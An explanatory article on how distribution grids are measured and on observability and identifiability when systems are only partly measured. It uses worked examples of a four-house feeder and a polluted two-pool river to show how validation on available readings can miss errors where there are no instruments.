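# Training models on partly measured systems, and the errors that validation misses

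## How a distribution grid is measured and how models learn from it

A partly measured system has instruments at only some of its points. Most large physical systems are partly measured. Floats sample only a small part of an ocean, for example, and most city streets have no air-quality station. Engineers and scientists fill the gaps with models, which they often train on the available readings. Such a model can match every reading and still be badly wrong where there is no instrument. The usual tests also rely on readings, so they can miss the error.

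Distribution grids, the medium- and low-voltage networks that carry electricity from substations to homes and businesses, are a clear example of partly measured systems. The physics of a cable is well understood, but on many streets nobody knows the voltage at a given house at a given moment because nobody measures it.

### From the substation to the house

Electricity has traditionally come from large power stations, through the high-voltage transmission grid, to a substation where a transformer lowers the voltage. Medium-voltage lines then carry the power to larger businesses and to local substations, where a second transformer lowers the voltage again to the level that household appliances use, nominally 230 volts in Europe. Several low-voltage lines usually leave this local transformer. Each line, together with the customers connected one after another along it, is called a feeder.

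Distribution grids made up over 70 million of the world's almost 80 million kilometres of power line in 2021, according to *From last mile to first mile*, a 2026 policy brief from the Berlin think tank Agora Energiewende.

An operator has to keep the voltage at every house inside a permitted band. A cable has resistance, so the voltage falls along its length, and it falls faster the more power the cable carries. On an evening when everyone is cooking, the house at the far end gets the lowest voltage, and it drops further if the neighbours are charging cars. At midday, rooftop solar panels may produce more power than the street uses, and the surplus flows back towards the transformer and raises the voltage, sometimes above the band.

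The transformer also has a limit, its rated power. Above that rating, the windings run hotter than the designers allowed for. A short overload usually does little harm, but repeated overloads age the insulation, and a severe one can blow a fuse and cut off the street. A single meter at the transformer is enough to detect an overload, because only the total load matters, but not to determine the voltages along the cable, which also depend on where each house draws its power.

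For most of the grid's history, operators didn't need to measure it in detail. They followed what Agora Energiewende calls a "set-and-forget" principle: they sized cables and transformers for the worst case, added a safety margin, and then did little beyond maintenance and occasional seasonal adjustments. Power flowed one way, demand was easy to forecast, and digital equipment cost much more than it does now. According to *Intraday residual transfer learning in minimally observed power distribution networks* (Lu, Stephen and Brown, 2024), engineers built most of Britain's distribution networks in the 1950s and 60s with cables thick enough for the growth in demand they projected, so the networks stayed largely unmonitored. Great Britain has more than 900,000 low-voltage substations, and monitoring them all would be extremely expensive.

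The old margins were generous, but they were not sized for electric cars. According to Agora Energiewende, the number of electric vehicles worldwide grew from under 20 million to almost 58 million in the three years to the end of 2024. The same streets are also getting heat pumps and solar panels. A feeder may now export power at noon and run close to its limit at seven in the evening. An operator with no instruments below the substation has little way of telling which feeders do this.

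### What the meters record

British operators have begun to install monitoring devices in substations, which they can read remotely in real time. Lu and colleagues call these locations data-rich and most of the rest of the network data-sparse. Below the substation, the only instruments are usually customers' electricity meters, which operators installed for billing.

The oldest meters are mechanical and keep a running total of kilowatt-hours, which somebody has to read, typically once a year. A yearly total of 3,500 kilowatt-hours is an average of 0.4 kilowatts, but it doesn't show how much the house draws on a January evening. Germany still had about 23 million mechanical meters in early 2026, according to *Smart meter rollout*, a March 2026 article on the German technology news site heise. A little over half of the country's meters were digital but had no connection to the operator. These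 communicate at most locally, for example through an infrared reading head that someone holds to the meter, so they are hardly more useful to the grid operator than mechanical ones.

A smart meter records consumption at short intervals and sends the readings to the operator or its agent. In Germany, the interval is 15 minutes, and the device consists of a digital meter and a communication unit called the gateway. According to the industry association ZVEI (2025), the digital meter can also measure the power a house feeds into the grid and the condition of the grid itself. Westnetz, a large German operator, told heise that only smart meters show what is happening at the lower voltage levels. Before smart meters, even the operator could not break consumption down by connection.

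A quarter-hourly smart-meter reading is an average, so a 2-kilowatt kettle that runs for three minutes appears as 0.4 kilowatts over the whole interval. Lu and colleagues also point out that smart meters often do not transmit in real time, so their readings reach the control centre after a delay. That delay is acceptable to a planner studying how a feeder behaved last winter, but an operator trying to prevent an overload this evening has to work from a forecast.

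The share of customers with a smart meter varies widely between countries, and Germany's is among the lowest. By the end of June 2025, its operators had installed 1.6 million smart meters, covering 3 percent of all metering points. Three months later the total was two million, or 3.8 percent, according to heise's *Smart Meter Rollout*. The newest figure from the Bundesnetzagentur, the German network regulator, is 5.9 percent of just over 54 million metering points at the end of June 2026, with 765,000 meters added in six months. The news agency dpa reported it that September in Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Smart Meter*.

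The figure in between, from the regulator's survey for the end of 2025, looks wrong. If there were 3.094 million smart meters by then, operators would have installed more than a million in one quarter and only 765,000 in the following two, and the total in June 2026 should have come to about 7 percent. The likely cause is an error in the fourth-quarter survey. *Smart-Meter-Rollout* (Jendrischik, 2026) reported that the recorded share had risen by just 0.4 points since the end of 2025, from 5.5 percent, and that the regulator attributed this to the survey error, according to the group that analysed the data. Without the error the rise was 1.5 points, which would put the true share at the end of 2025 nearer 4.4 percent.

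Even the corrected count is probably a little low. Metering companies that compete with the default operators don't have to report their numbers, and Bayern Innovativ's *A cumbersome reporting procedure for the rollout* (2026) notes that the official statistics rest on quarterly returns from around 800 operators and lag behind installations. Correcting for both is unlikely to bring Germany level with the rest of Europe. ACER, the EU's agency for cooperation between energy regulators, puts coverage at 66 percent of the household customers it monitors in the EU and Norway in *High energy bills and fixed contracts continue to prevail* (2026). Most member states are above 80 percent and several are below 20. ACER counts households while the German regulator counts all metering points, so their percentages aren't strictly comparable, but the gap is far too wide for that to matter. In ACER's table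 for the end of 2025, Germany came last among the countries with data, behind Czechia at 8 percent and Hungary at 9.5.

A national percentage also doesn't show how unevenly smart meters are spread across feeders. If 5.9 percent of customers had one and they were chosen at random, a feeder with 30 customers would have about two smart meters on average, and roughly one such feeder in six would have none. In practice, German law puts certain customers first, such as those who use at least 6,000 kilowatt-hours a year (Bundesnetzagentur, 2026). Operators also move at very different speeds. Jendrischik counted 41 that had installed no smart meters by the end of June 2026, while two of the largest had equipped 60 percent of the customers the law requires. This clustering leaves more feeders with no smart meter than the one-in-six estimate suggests.

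Even when nearly every home in a country has a smart meter, grid operators may get very little detailed data. In Austria, customers can choose whether their meter passes on quarter-hourly values, and by the end of 2022 only 7 percent had opted in, according to a speech in the lower house of parliament, the Nationalrat (2026).

### What operators want from a model

The most direct use of a model is to estimate voltages where there is no meter. Engineers have done a version of this since 1970, when Fred Schweppe introduced state estimation to power systems. The state of a grid is the set of quantities that fully describes it at one moment, such as the voltage at every point. State estimation computes the most likely state from the available readings and a model of the network, which includes how the cables connect and the length and resistance of each one. Operators use it widely on transmission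 grids, where instruments are plentiful. It has spread much more slowly on distribution grids, and Lu and colleagues give the shortage of readings as one of the main reasons.

Operators also want warning of overloads. If a forecast for tomorrow evening shows a transformer above its rating, they have time to switch part of the load to another line. Lu and colleagues built a forecasting method for networks where only one substation has a full set of data. They trained a day-ahead model there, then adjusted its forecasts for other substations using the errors it made at those substations during the day. The state estimate uses the adjusted forecasts in place of missing readings.

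Planning works on a scale of years. When someone asks to connect a row of car chargers, the operator has to decide whether the existing cable can take them, whether to lay a thicker one, or whether slowing the charging at busy times would be enough. Agora Energiewende argues that operators need accurate digital models of the grid to make that choice. An estimate that is too cautious leads the operator to lay unnecessary cable or refuse the connection, while one that is too optimistic leaves a street with voltages outside the permitted band. In the Netherlands, the wait for a new low-voltage connection rose from 33 to 44 weeks between 2022 and 2025. Agora's brief lists poor information about where the grid has spare capacity as one reason queues are growing.

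### Training, held-out data and error

A trained model can do all or part of any of these jobs. It is a formula with adjustable numbers, from a handful to millions. Say an operator wants to estimate the voltage at a house from the power reading at the transformer, the hour of the day and the outdoor temperature. The training data are past records of these three inputs, each paired with the voltage a meter recorded at the house at that time. A program runs the formula on these inputs, compares each result with the recorded voltage, and adjusts the numbers to shrink the gap. It repeats this, often many thousands of times, until the gap stops getting smaller.

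A close fit to the training data is weak evidence that a model will work on new data, because a model with enough adjustable numbers can reproduce the training readings, noise included, and still fail on the next day's. In held-out validation, developers therefore set aside some of the readings, perhaps a fifth, before training and test the finished model on them.

Developers usually summarize a model's error as a single number. Suppose the recorded voltages are 230, 228 and 229 volts, and the model's outputs for the same moments are 231, 226 and 229. The model is off by 1, 2 and 0 volts, so the mean absolute error is 1 volt. Many developers prefer the root-mean-square error, which is the square root of the average squared error. It gives large errors more weight, and in this example it is about 1.3 volts.

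An error of 1 volt on held-out readings measures the model's accuracy on readings like those. Lu and colleagues write that traditional machine learning assumes training and test data have the same kinds of input and the same distribution. If an operator has smart meters at two houses out of thirty, the training and held-out readings both come from those two. The error doesn't include the other twenty-eight houses, because they have no recorded values to compare with the model's output.

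### Four houses on one line

In an invented example, a feeder supplies four houses in a line from a transformer, with house 1 nearest and house 4 at the far end. The cable has four segments, the first from the transformer to house 1, the second from house 1 to house 2, and so on. The meter at the transformer reads 12 kilowatts, which is all the power entering the feeder. House 1 has a smart meter that reads 2 kilowatts. Houses 2, 3 and 4 are unmetered. None of the houses has solar panels, so power only flows away from the transformer.

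The voltage drops by 0.25 percent along each segment for every kilowatt the segment carries, and each segment carries the power for all the houses beyond it. The first segment carries the full 12 kilowatts, so the voltage at house 1 is 12 × 0.25 = 3 percent lower than at the transformer. The drops add up from one segment to the next. The total drop from the transformer to any house may not exceed 10 percent, so if the transformer supplies 230 volts, every house must get at least 207.

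Real feeders usually have three phases with uneven loads, the voltage drop is not exactly proportional to the power, and some of the power turns into heat on the way. The example ignores these complications. It also assumes that both meters are exact, both readings arrive at once, and the cable data are correct. The operator lacks only a reading from each of the last three houses, and must determine whether the voltage at house 4 is within the limit.

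## Observability: what the readings determine about the current state

The operator of the four-house feeder has two readings, 12 kilowatts at the transformer and 2 at house 1, and four unknown loads. Houses 2, 3 and 4 must be drawing the other 10 kilowatts between them, but the readings fit any way of dividing it. Here are three:

| House 2 | House 3 | House 4 | Voltage drop at house 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
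| 3.33 kW | 3.33 kW | 3.33 kW | 8 percent |
| 0 kW | 0 kW | 10 kW | 10.5 percent |
| 10 kW | 0 kW | 0 kW | 5.5 percent |

With an equal split, the four cable segments carry 12, 10, 6.67 and 3.33 kilowatts, which gives 32 × 0.25 = 8 percent. If house 4 draws all 10 kilowatts, the segments carry 12, 10, 10 and 10, which gives 10.5 percent. If house 2 does, they carry 12, 10, 0 and 0, which gives 5.5 percent. Only the house 4 case breaks the 10 percent limit, but both meters show the same numbers in all three cases, so a better algorithm couldn't distinguish them from these readings.

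Engineers call a state observable if the available readings determine it uniquely. They can usually check this before estimating the state, because observability depends mainly on where the meters are and what they measure.

### The measurement model and its rank

The standard description is z = h(x) + e, where z is the list of readings and x is the state. The function h uses the network model to calculate what each meter would show in state x, and e combines the meter errors and the inaccuracies of the model. *Monitoring and Optimization for Power Grids* (Giannakis, Kekatos and colleagues, 2013) defines the state as the voltage at every node, including its phase angle, which is the timing of the alternating wave. Every current and power flow can be calculated from those voltages and the cable data. *Gradient-Based Multi-Area Distribution System State Estimation* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues,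 2019) instead uses the power drawn or supplied at each node, which works just as well on a line fed from one end. The state in the four-house example is likewise the list of four loads.

State estimation finds the state x whose predicted readings h(x) are closest to the actual readings z. It usually minimizes the sum of the squared differences, with more weight on the readings that engineers trust more.

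In a real grid h is nonlinear, because power depends on voltage multiplied by current. For observability analysis, engineers replace it with a linear approximation, Hx. The matrix H has one row for each reading and one column for each unknown, and each entry is the change in that reading when that unknown rises by one unit. The transformer meter measures the sum of all four loads, so its row is (1, 1, 1, 1). The row for house 1's meter is (1, 0, 0, 0).

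The rank of H is the largest number of its rows that are independent, meaning that none of them can be made by adding, subtracting or scaling the others. The state is observable if the rank equals the number of unknowns. The feeder has four unknowns, but its H has rank 2, so its state is not observable.

The null space of H contains every change to the state that alters no reading, meaning every d for which Hd = 0. One such change is (0, 1, −1, 0), in which house 2 draws a kilowatt more and house 3 a kilowatt less. Another is (0, 0, 1, −1), which moves a kilowatt from house 4 to house 3. Any other undetectable change is a combination of these two, so the null space has two dimensions. Its dimension is always the number of unknowns minus the rank of H.

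Adding a meter raises the rank only if its reading can't be calculated from the others. Suppose the operator puts a backup meter on the transformer and another on the cable between houses 1 and 2. There are now four readings for four unknowns, but the rank is still 2, because the backup repeats the 12 kilowatts and the cable meter shows 10, which the operator could have found by subtraction. *Calculations*, in the documentation of the open-source grid calculation program power-grid-model, warns that having enough measurements is necessary but that they also have to be in the right places.

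### A map of what the readings determine

An unobservable state can still have observable parts. To test a single quantity, an engineer checks whether any change in the null space alters it. House 2's load fails, since it can trade kilowatts with house 3. The voltage at house 2 passes, because it depends only on the power in the first two segments, and those carry 12 and 10 kilowatts however the last three houses divide the load. The same test on every quantity gives a map of the feeder:

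| | House 1 | House 2 | House 3 | House 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Load | 2 kW | 0 to 10 kW | 0 to 10 kW | 0 to 10 kW |
| Power in the segment leading to the house | 12 kW | 10 kW | 0 to 10 kW | 0 to 10 kW |
| Voltage drop | 3 percent | 5.5 percent | 5.5 to 8 percent | 5.5 to 10.5 percent |

The single numbers are observable and the ranges are not. House 2 has no meter, yet the operator knows its voltage exactly.

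Zhou and colleagues summarize such a map with an observability index, the rank divided by the number of unknowns. They count two unknowns per node because alternating current has active power, which does the useful work, and reactive power, which flows back and forth. The example has only active power, so its index is 2/4, or 50 percent. The index is a crude summary because it would still be 50 percent if the operator swapped the power meter at house 1 for a voltage meter at house 4, even though the operator could then read the answer directly from the new meter. *Functional observability and target state estimation in large-scale networks* (2022) is about finding the smallest set of sensors that determines a chosen group of variables in a large network, which usually takes far fewer sensors than determining the whole state.

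A range of possible voltages can be enough to act on. In *Real-time Assessment of Distribution Grid Security through Adaptive Smart Meter Measurements*, Chen and Roald (2026) assume that each load lies between known bounds and calculate the lowest and highest voltages that the readings allow at every node. On the four-house feeder, the only bound so far is that no load is negative. If a fuse also stops each house from drawing more than 7 kilowatts, the worst case is 7 kilowatts at house 4 and 3 at house 3, which gives a voltage drop of 9.75 percent. The operator can then certify that the feeder is within its limit without knowing which houses are using the power.

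Without the fuse, the worst case is 10.5 percent, which proves only that a violation is possible. Zhang, Roald and Singh (2026), in *Optimal Measurement Selection for Certifiable Voltage Monitoring in Power Distribution Systems*, point out that nobody can tell a true undervoltage from a potential one here without additional measurements. The certificate is also valid only if the bounds hold. A fuse is a physical limit, but Zhang and colleagues also allow bounds from past measurements or forecasts, and conditions on an unusual evening can fall outside those.

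### How software finds the observable parts

On a grid with thousands of nodes a program has to do this, and there are two main ways.

Numerical methods work on the matrix itself. A common one multiplies H by its transpose (the same matrix with rows and columns swapped), which gives a square matrix with a row and column for each unknown. The program then eliminates the unknowns one at a time, dividing at each step by a number called the pivot. A zero pivot means the readings do not determine that unknown. For the four-house feeder the pivots are 2, ½, 0 and 0, so two unknowns remain free. On a large grid, rounding can turn a true zero into something like 0.0000000001, so the programmer has to choose a threshold below which a pivot counts as zero. Cosovic, Delalic and colleagues (2019), in *Observability Analysis for Large-Scale Power Systems Using Factor Graphs*, call this the major drawback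 of numerical methods, because a badly chosen threshold can give the wrong answer.

Topological methods avoid the arithmetic by treating the grid as nodes joined by lines. They try to build a spanning tree, a set of lines that connects every node without forming a loop. Each line in the tree needs its own measurement, either on the line or at one of its end nodes. On the feeder, the transformer meter covers the segment to house 1, and house 1's meter covers the segment to house 2. No measurement is left for the last two segments, so the tree stops at house 2.

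The pieces that remain are observable islands, parts of the grid in which the readings determine the flow on every line. In this grid, the islands are the stretch from the transformer to house 2, house 3 alone, and house 4 alone. This agrees with the map, since the operator can follow the voltage only as far as house 2.

Grids with loops take more steps. Cosovic and colleagues give an example with six nodes and four meters. Two meters record the flow on a line, between nodes 1 and 2 and between nodes 4 and 5. The others record the net power entering the grid at node 3 and at node 5. The unknowns are the six phase angles, and since only differences between angles affect the flows, a rank of 5 would be enough. Four meters can't reach it. The procedure in Cosovic, Kundacina and colleagues (2025), in *JuliaGrid*, a paper on an open-source program for state estimation, finds the islands like this:

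1. Join the nodes on either side of each metered line. This makes two islands, nodes 1 and 2 and nodes 4 and 5.
2. Look for a node meter that can attach one more piece. Power entering at node 5 can leave only towards nodes 4 and 6. The flow to node 4 is already known, so the flow to node 6 follows, and node 6 joins the island.
3. Check whether the remaining meters can merge anything together. Node 3 has lines to nodes 1, 2 and 4, and its one meter gives only the sum of three unknown flows, so node 3 stays on its own.

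The result is three islands. One more meter, on the line between nodes 1 and 3, would connect them all. The operator can therefore also use the islands to see where more information is needed, as Giannakis and colleagues note.

### Observable does not mean accurate

The rank condition treats every reading as exact. With real meters, a state can be observable and the estimate still useless.

Suppose the operator adds voltage meters at houses 3 and 4. The rank rises to 4, and every load becomes observable. House 4's load follows from the difference between the two voltages, since each kilowatt it draws lowers its voltage by 0.25 percent relative to house 3. Suppose also that each voltage meter has a typical error of 1 percent, as in Zhou and colleagues' simulations. An error of 1 percent in either voltage shifts the estimate of house 4's load by 4 kilowatts. If the two meters' errors are independent,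 the typical error in the estimate is about 5.7 kilowatts, while the three unmetered houses draw only 10 kilowatts in total. The voltage at house 4 still has a typical error of only 1 percent, because a meter measures it directly.

Engineers call a problem ill-conditioned if small errors in the readings cause large errors in the solution. Giannakis and colleagues suggest that accuracy is probably a more meaningful criterion than observability for deciding where to put instruments. That seems right for a distribution grid with few meters, because the rank test can prove that the readings cannot determine a quantity, but passing it gives little indication of how large the error will be.

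Observability also doesn't guarantee that anyone would notice a faulty meter. If the operator puts power meters at houses 2 and 3 instead, the feeder has exactly four independent readings for four loads. If the meter at house 3 then reads 1 kilowatt too low, the estimate assigns the missing kilowatt to house 4 and still fits all four readings perfectly. Engineers call each of these readings critical, because removing any one of them would make the state unobservable. The estimate always matches a critical reading exactly, however wrong the reading is. A fifth meter at house 4 would reveal the mismatch, but not which of the five was at fault.

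### Filling the gap with pseudo-measurements

When the rank of H is too low, operators usually supply the missing rows with pseudo-measurements. A pseudo-measurement is an assumed or predicted value used in place of a missing reading, such as a typical evening load estimated from past bills. If the operator assumes 3.33 kilowatts each for houses 2 and 3, H gains two independent rows and its rank rises to 4. The solver then runs and returns a voltage drop of 8 percent at house 4. If the operator had assumed zero for both houses, the solver would also have run, but it would have returned 10.5 percent.

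Two different states of a grid can both fit the same real readings exactly. Zhou and colleagues prove that adding pseudo-measurements (estimates used in place of meter readings) for every load makes a network "100%" observable by their index, and they say that this assumes no new information. The index does not distinguish between measured and estimated values, so a figure of 100 percent for a distribution grid may be lower when calculated from the real readings alone.

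Readings correct part of a guess. Suppose the operator assumes that the three unmetered houses use 3 kilowatts each, for a total of 9. The meters show that the true total is 10, so the estimate rises to 3.33 each. This corrects only the total, and the equal split is still the operator's assumption. In general, the readings cannot correct an error in the null space.

The usual tests for bad data won't find such an error either. *JuliaGrid* adds only pseudo-measurements that are independent of the readings and of each other, so they don't change the parts already determined. But this independence also makes every added value critical, and a critical value always appears to fit.

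Some loads in a network are known without a meter. Many nodes are only junctions with no customer connected, so their load is certainly zero. In the large test feeder that Zhou and colleagues simulated, fewer than 30 percent of the nodes had loads. With voltage meters at 3.6 percent of the nodes and pseudo-measurements for all loads, their average voltage error was 0.35 percent, and they give the small share of nodes with loads as one reason for this good result. Another reason is probably that their pseudo-measurements had independent random errors centred on the true loads. Such errors partly cancel along a feeder, whereas the errors from a forecast that misses new car chargers at every house would not.

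Combining pseudo-measurements with meter readings also makes the calculation ill-conditioned. If a voltage meter has a typical error of 1 percent and a pseudo-measurement has one of 50 percent, the solver should give the meter reading 2,500 times the weight. On the same test feeder, the standard solver, Gauss–Newton, had an average voltage error of more than 1.5 percent. Zhou and colleagues got their 0.35 percent with a method that approaches the solution in many small steps. They suspect that the standard solver loses accuracy when it inverts a badly scaled matrix. *JuliaGrid* instead offers a factorization that is less sensitive to rounding. These methods reduce arithmetic errors but do not correct errors in the pseudo-measurements.

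### What a history of readings can add

So far the readings have all come from a single moment. If a system changes according to a known law, its past readings can reveal variables that no instrument measures.

Rudolf Kalman worked out the observability condition for linear systems around 1960. The state x changes according to dx/dt = Ax, where the matrix A is the law, and the instruments record y = Cx. *Lecture Notes on Control System Theory and Design* (2020) derives the condition by differentiating the readings. At the start, the readings equal Cx, their first derivative equals CAx, their second equals CA²x, and so on. For a state with n unknowns, the system is observable if the matrix formed by stacking C, CA, CA² and so on up to CAⁿ⁻¹ has rank n.

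*Observability of complex systems via conserved quantities* (2024) includes an example with two quantities, R and S. R grows at a rate of aR, and S shrinks at the same rate. If a is 0.1 per hour and S is falling by 3 units an hour, R must be 30, so a record of S is enough to determine both quantities. A record of R gives the rate at which S is falling but not the value of S, because R's behaviour doesn't depend on where S started. The observability matrix has rows (0, 1) and (−a, 0) when S is measured, with rank 2, and rows (1, 0) and (a, 0) when R is measured, with rank 1.

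Household loads are harder because no physical law determines when someone will switch on an oven. Giannakis and colleagues describe a simple and widely used model of a changing grid in which the next state equals the present one plus a random step. A is then the identity matrix, so CA equals C and the tall matrix only repeats its first rows. For the four-house feeder, the tall matrix for a year of quarter-hourly readings would still have rank 2. Data might reveal a more useful pattern in the loads, but whether a model can learn it is a separate question, called identifiability.

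An operator can sometimes determine more of the state by assuming something about how the loads change. *Enhancing Observability in Distribution Grids using Smart Meter Data* (2016) combines smart-meter readings from two moments and solves for both states together, using equations that link them. It proves that the combined problem is solvable for almost all states if the metered nodes are in suitable places. The method relies on conventional loads staying nearly the same between the two moments, and it needs the full nonlinear equations. In the simplified four-house example, a second pair of readings with unchanged loads at houses 2, 3 and 4 would only give the sum of those loads again.

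Generators suit Kalman's approach much better, because their internal variables obey known equations. But these equations are nonlinear, and the standard test has to differentiate them symbolically, which produces longer formulas at every step. The test took about two hours for a system with three generators and 21 state variables. *Graph approach for observability analysis in power system dynamic state estimation* (Kandivalasa and Netto, 2025) cut that to under five seconds by looking only at which variables depend on which.

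Their method draws an arrow from each variable to every variable that appears in its equation. It then finds groups whose members all depend on one another, directly or through a chain. A group that no outside variable depends on is a root, and it needs at least one measurement of its own because measurements of other variables carry no information about it. In the earlier example S is a root, since R's equation doesn't contain it. The computing time grows in proportion to the number of variables and arrows, so the method should scale to large grids, although the largest system Kandivalasa and Netto tested had three generators.

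The graph test is fast because it ignores the numbers in the equations, so it can pass a system that is not observable. For example, a measured variable might change in response to the sum of two hidden ones that decay at exactly the same rate. The measured variable is the only root, so the system passes the graph test, but it fails Kalman's test because the record shows only the sum. A pass on the graph test therefore needs a numerical check. *Algebraic Observability for Power System Dynamic State Estimation* (2026) presents a newer rank test that works on the equations themselves, including the network constraints that hold at every instant.

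### When the network model is wrong

Every test in this section assumes the network model is correct. The matrix H comes from the operator's records of how the cables run, which switches are closed and where each customer is connected. If the records are wrong, the results apply to the grid in the records and may not hold for the real one.

Suppose a clerk has registered house 4's smart meter as house 1's. The reading of 2 kilowatts then belongs to the end of the line, and houses 1, 2 and 3 share the other 10. The rank is still 2 and the map looks the same. It shows a voltage drop of exactly 5.5 percent at house 2, when the true value could be anywhere from 3.5 to 6. It also shows a possible drop of 10.5 percent at house 4, where the drop cannot exceed 9.5. Wrong cable data cause similar errors. If the true drop is 0.3 percent per kilowatt and segment instead of 0.25, the drop at house 2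 is 6.6 percent, not the 5.5 that the map marks as determined. In neither case would the two readings conflict with the model.

Switch positions cause the same problem on larger grids. A program called the topology processor builds the network model from reported switch positions before the observability analysis starts. According to Giannakis and colleagues, operators don't monitor every circuit breaker, and the reported positions of monitored breakers may be wrong. With plenty of redundant readings, such an error shows up as a poor fit between the model and the readings, but is hard to trace to a particular switch.

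Engineers can also treat doubtful connections as unknowns. Generalized state estimation adds the power flow through each uncertain switch or line to the state and estimates it with the other variables. Each added flow gives H another column, so the operator needs more independent readings for H to reach full rank.

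## Identifiability: what training data determine about the system

An observability test takes the laws of a system as given. The operator of the four-house feeder, for example, already had the cable data. A developer who trains a model often has to learn the laws from past readings. A model, or part of one, is identifiable if the training data determine it uniquely.

A system can pass one test and fail the other. Suppose every house on the feeder has a meter, so all four loads are observable, but nobody has the cable data. The operator puts a temporary voltage meter at house 4 and trains a model to calculate the voltage drop there from the four loads. The correct formula, in percent, is

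0.25 × load 1 + 0.5 × load 2 + 0.75 × load 3 + 1 × load 4,

because the power for each house passes through one more segment than the power for the house before it. If houses 3 and 4 always drew equal power during the recording, the data fix only the sum of the last two coefficients, 1.75. A model with 0.875 for both fits every reading. When house 4 later charges a car at 8 kilowatts and house 3 doesn't, that model puts the voltage drop 1 percentage point too low. Another year of equal loads would not have revealed the mistake.

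### Two models of one river

The same thing happens in systems that change over time. In another invented example, a river has an upper and a lower pool, and a factory discharges a pollutant into the lower one. Instruments measure the amount in both pools every hour, without error. The true laws are

lower pool next hour = 0.5 × lower pool + c × upper pool + discharge

upper pool next hour = d × upper pool

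where d is the share of pollutant that stays in the upper pool and c the share that reaches the lower one. The developer has to learn all the numbers from the record.

During the recording, the upper pool is clean. The factory releases 8 kilograms, and the lower pool holds 8, 4, 2 and 1 kilograms in successive hours, which gives the factor of 0.5. The readings don't determine c and d, because both multiply the amount in the upper pool, which is always zero. A fast-flow model with c = 0.5 and d = 0.5 matches every reading, and so does a slow-flow model with c = 0.1 and d = 0.9. Both would still match the readings for any other discharge from the factory.

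Then a lorry spills 10 kilograms into the upper pool. The two models forecast these amounts for the lower pool:

| Hours after the spill | Fast-flow model | Slow-flow model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 kg | 1 kg |
| 2 | 5 kg | 1.4 kg |
| 3 | 3.75 kg | 1.5 kg |
| 4 | 2.5 kg | 1.5 kg |

If a waterworks has to close its intake at 3 kilograms of pollutant, only one of the two models gives a warning. Pollutant in the upper pool is a blind spot, a condition that no reading constrains, even though the upper pool has a working instrument.

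### The visible subspace

*Limits of Learning Linear Dynamics from Experiments* (Ulusarslan, Kilbertus and Schneider, 2026) works out exactly which part of a linear system one recording can determine. The systems follow dx/dt = Ax + Bu, where x is the state, with n variables, u is the external input, and A and B are unknown matrices. The results also apply to hourly steps like those of the river. An experiment consists of a starting state x₀ and an input signal.

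The visible subspace is the set of all linear combinations of x₀, the columns of B, and the results of multiplying these by A up to n − 1 times. A trajectory starts in this subspace and can't leave it, because the state changes at each moment by Ax + Bu, and if x lies in the subspace, so do Ax and Bu. In the river, the visible subspace is the line of states in which the upper pool is empty.

The main theorem applies to a recording that is informative, meaning that the state and the input together vary in every direction open to them. All systems that reproduce such a recording have the same B and behave identically inside the visible subspace. Outside it they can differ in any way at all. If the subspace has dimension k, and the first k coordinates describe it, every matching A has the form

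| | Visible part | Rest |
|---|---|---|
| **Effect on the visible part** | fixed | free |
| **Effect on the rest** | zero | free |

There are n(n − k) free entries. The river has n = 2 and k = 1, so two entries are free, c and d. The data determine the whole system only if the visible subspace fills the state space. In the river, a little pollutant in the upper pool at the start would have been enough to meet this condition.

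After one informative recording, further experiments that start from the same state and drive the system through the same inputs add no information, however long they run. To distinguish between the models that still fit the data, an experimenter has to start the system in a different state or apply an input at a new point.

An uninformative recording determines even less about the system. Suppose the factory discharges a steady 4 kilograms an hour and the amount in the lower pool stays at 8 kilograms. The developer wants to estimate what fraction of the pollutant stays in the pool each hour and what fraction of the discharge reaches it. The true values are 0.5 and 1, which give 0.5 × 8 + 1 × 4 = 8. But 0.75 and 0.5 fit equally well, since 0.75 × 8 + 0.5 × 4 = 8. If the factory stops, the pool will hold 4 kilograms an hour later, but a model with the wrong values predicts 6. This error lies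 inside the visible subspace, and a more varied discharge would have revealed it.

Persistent excitation is the technical condition for enough variety. An input is persistently exciting of order r if no combination of the input and its first r − 1 derivatives, with fixed coefficients that are not all zero, stays zero throughout the recording. A nonzero constant input has order 1, because its derivative is zero. A single sine wave has order 2, because its second derivative is a multiple of the wave. Ulusarslan and colleagues prove that order k + 1 guarantees an informative recording. For the river, k + 1 is 2, so a discharge that rises and falls like a sine wave is enough.

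Grid operators rarely choose their inputs, since customers decide when to switch things on. An ordinary record therefore contains only the input variation that happened to occur, though deliberately disturbing the grid can supply some of what is missing.

Ulusarslan and colleagues also tested four learning methods on 270 simulated systems with ten variables each, choosing the inputs so that every recording was informative. Without noise, three of the methods recovered the visible part almost exactly, but their error for the full system stayed well above zero. The fourth, which used the step-by-step training common for neural networks, had larger errors for both the visible part and the full system. As the visible subspace grew from five dimensions to ten, the full-system error fell for all four methods.

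The starting state made a large difference. Ulusarslan and colleagues studied systems that the inputs alone could not fully reach, and varied how many variables started at zero. The full system was identifiable in 27 percent of cases when each variable had a one-in-four chance of starting at a nonzero value, and in all cases when every variable did. Some of these results may be of little practical use, because a system that is identifiable in theory can be so close to the limit that slight noise ruins the estimate. The paper gives two measures of how close a system is to that limit.

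All of this assumes exact measurements of the full state, or readings that determine it. Two smart meters on a distribution grid feeder provide far less information than that.

### When part of the state is hidden

Hidden variables create a second kind of ambiguity, which a richer input doesn't necessarily remove. In the simplest case, an equation has too many unknown numbers. *Structure is information* (Norden, Oostwal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example dx/dt = −abx. A record of x determines the product ab, but not a and b separately. If ab is 6, a and b could be 2 and 3, or 1 and 6. The paper distinguishes this structural problem, which no amount of data can fix, from the practical problem of noisy or badly timed readings. When a system is only partly measured, its unmeasured variables often enter the readings in fixed combinations like this one.

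*Symmetric Linear Dynamical Systems are Learnable from Few Observations* (Vu, Lokhov and Vuffray, 2025) shows exactly what stays ambiguous for linear systems with random disturbances. It divides the matrix A into block B for links among measured variables, block C for links between measured and hidden variables, and block E for links among hidden variables. (This B is not the input matrix above.) Rotating the hidden variables changes C and E but not the probability of any possible record of the measured variables.

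Suppose one measured variable has two hidden neighbours. In one model, the first neighbour has a link of strength 0.4 to the measured variable and keeps half its value at each step, while the second keeps a tenth of its value and has no links. Rotating the hidden pair by 45 degrees gives a second model, in which both neighbours have links of strength 0.28 to the measured variable, with opposite signs, and influence each other. Both models fit any record of the measured variable equally well, so a developer can't tell from these data whether the second neighbour is connected to anything.

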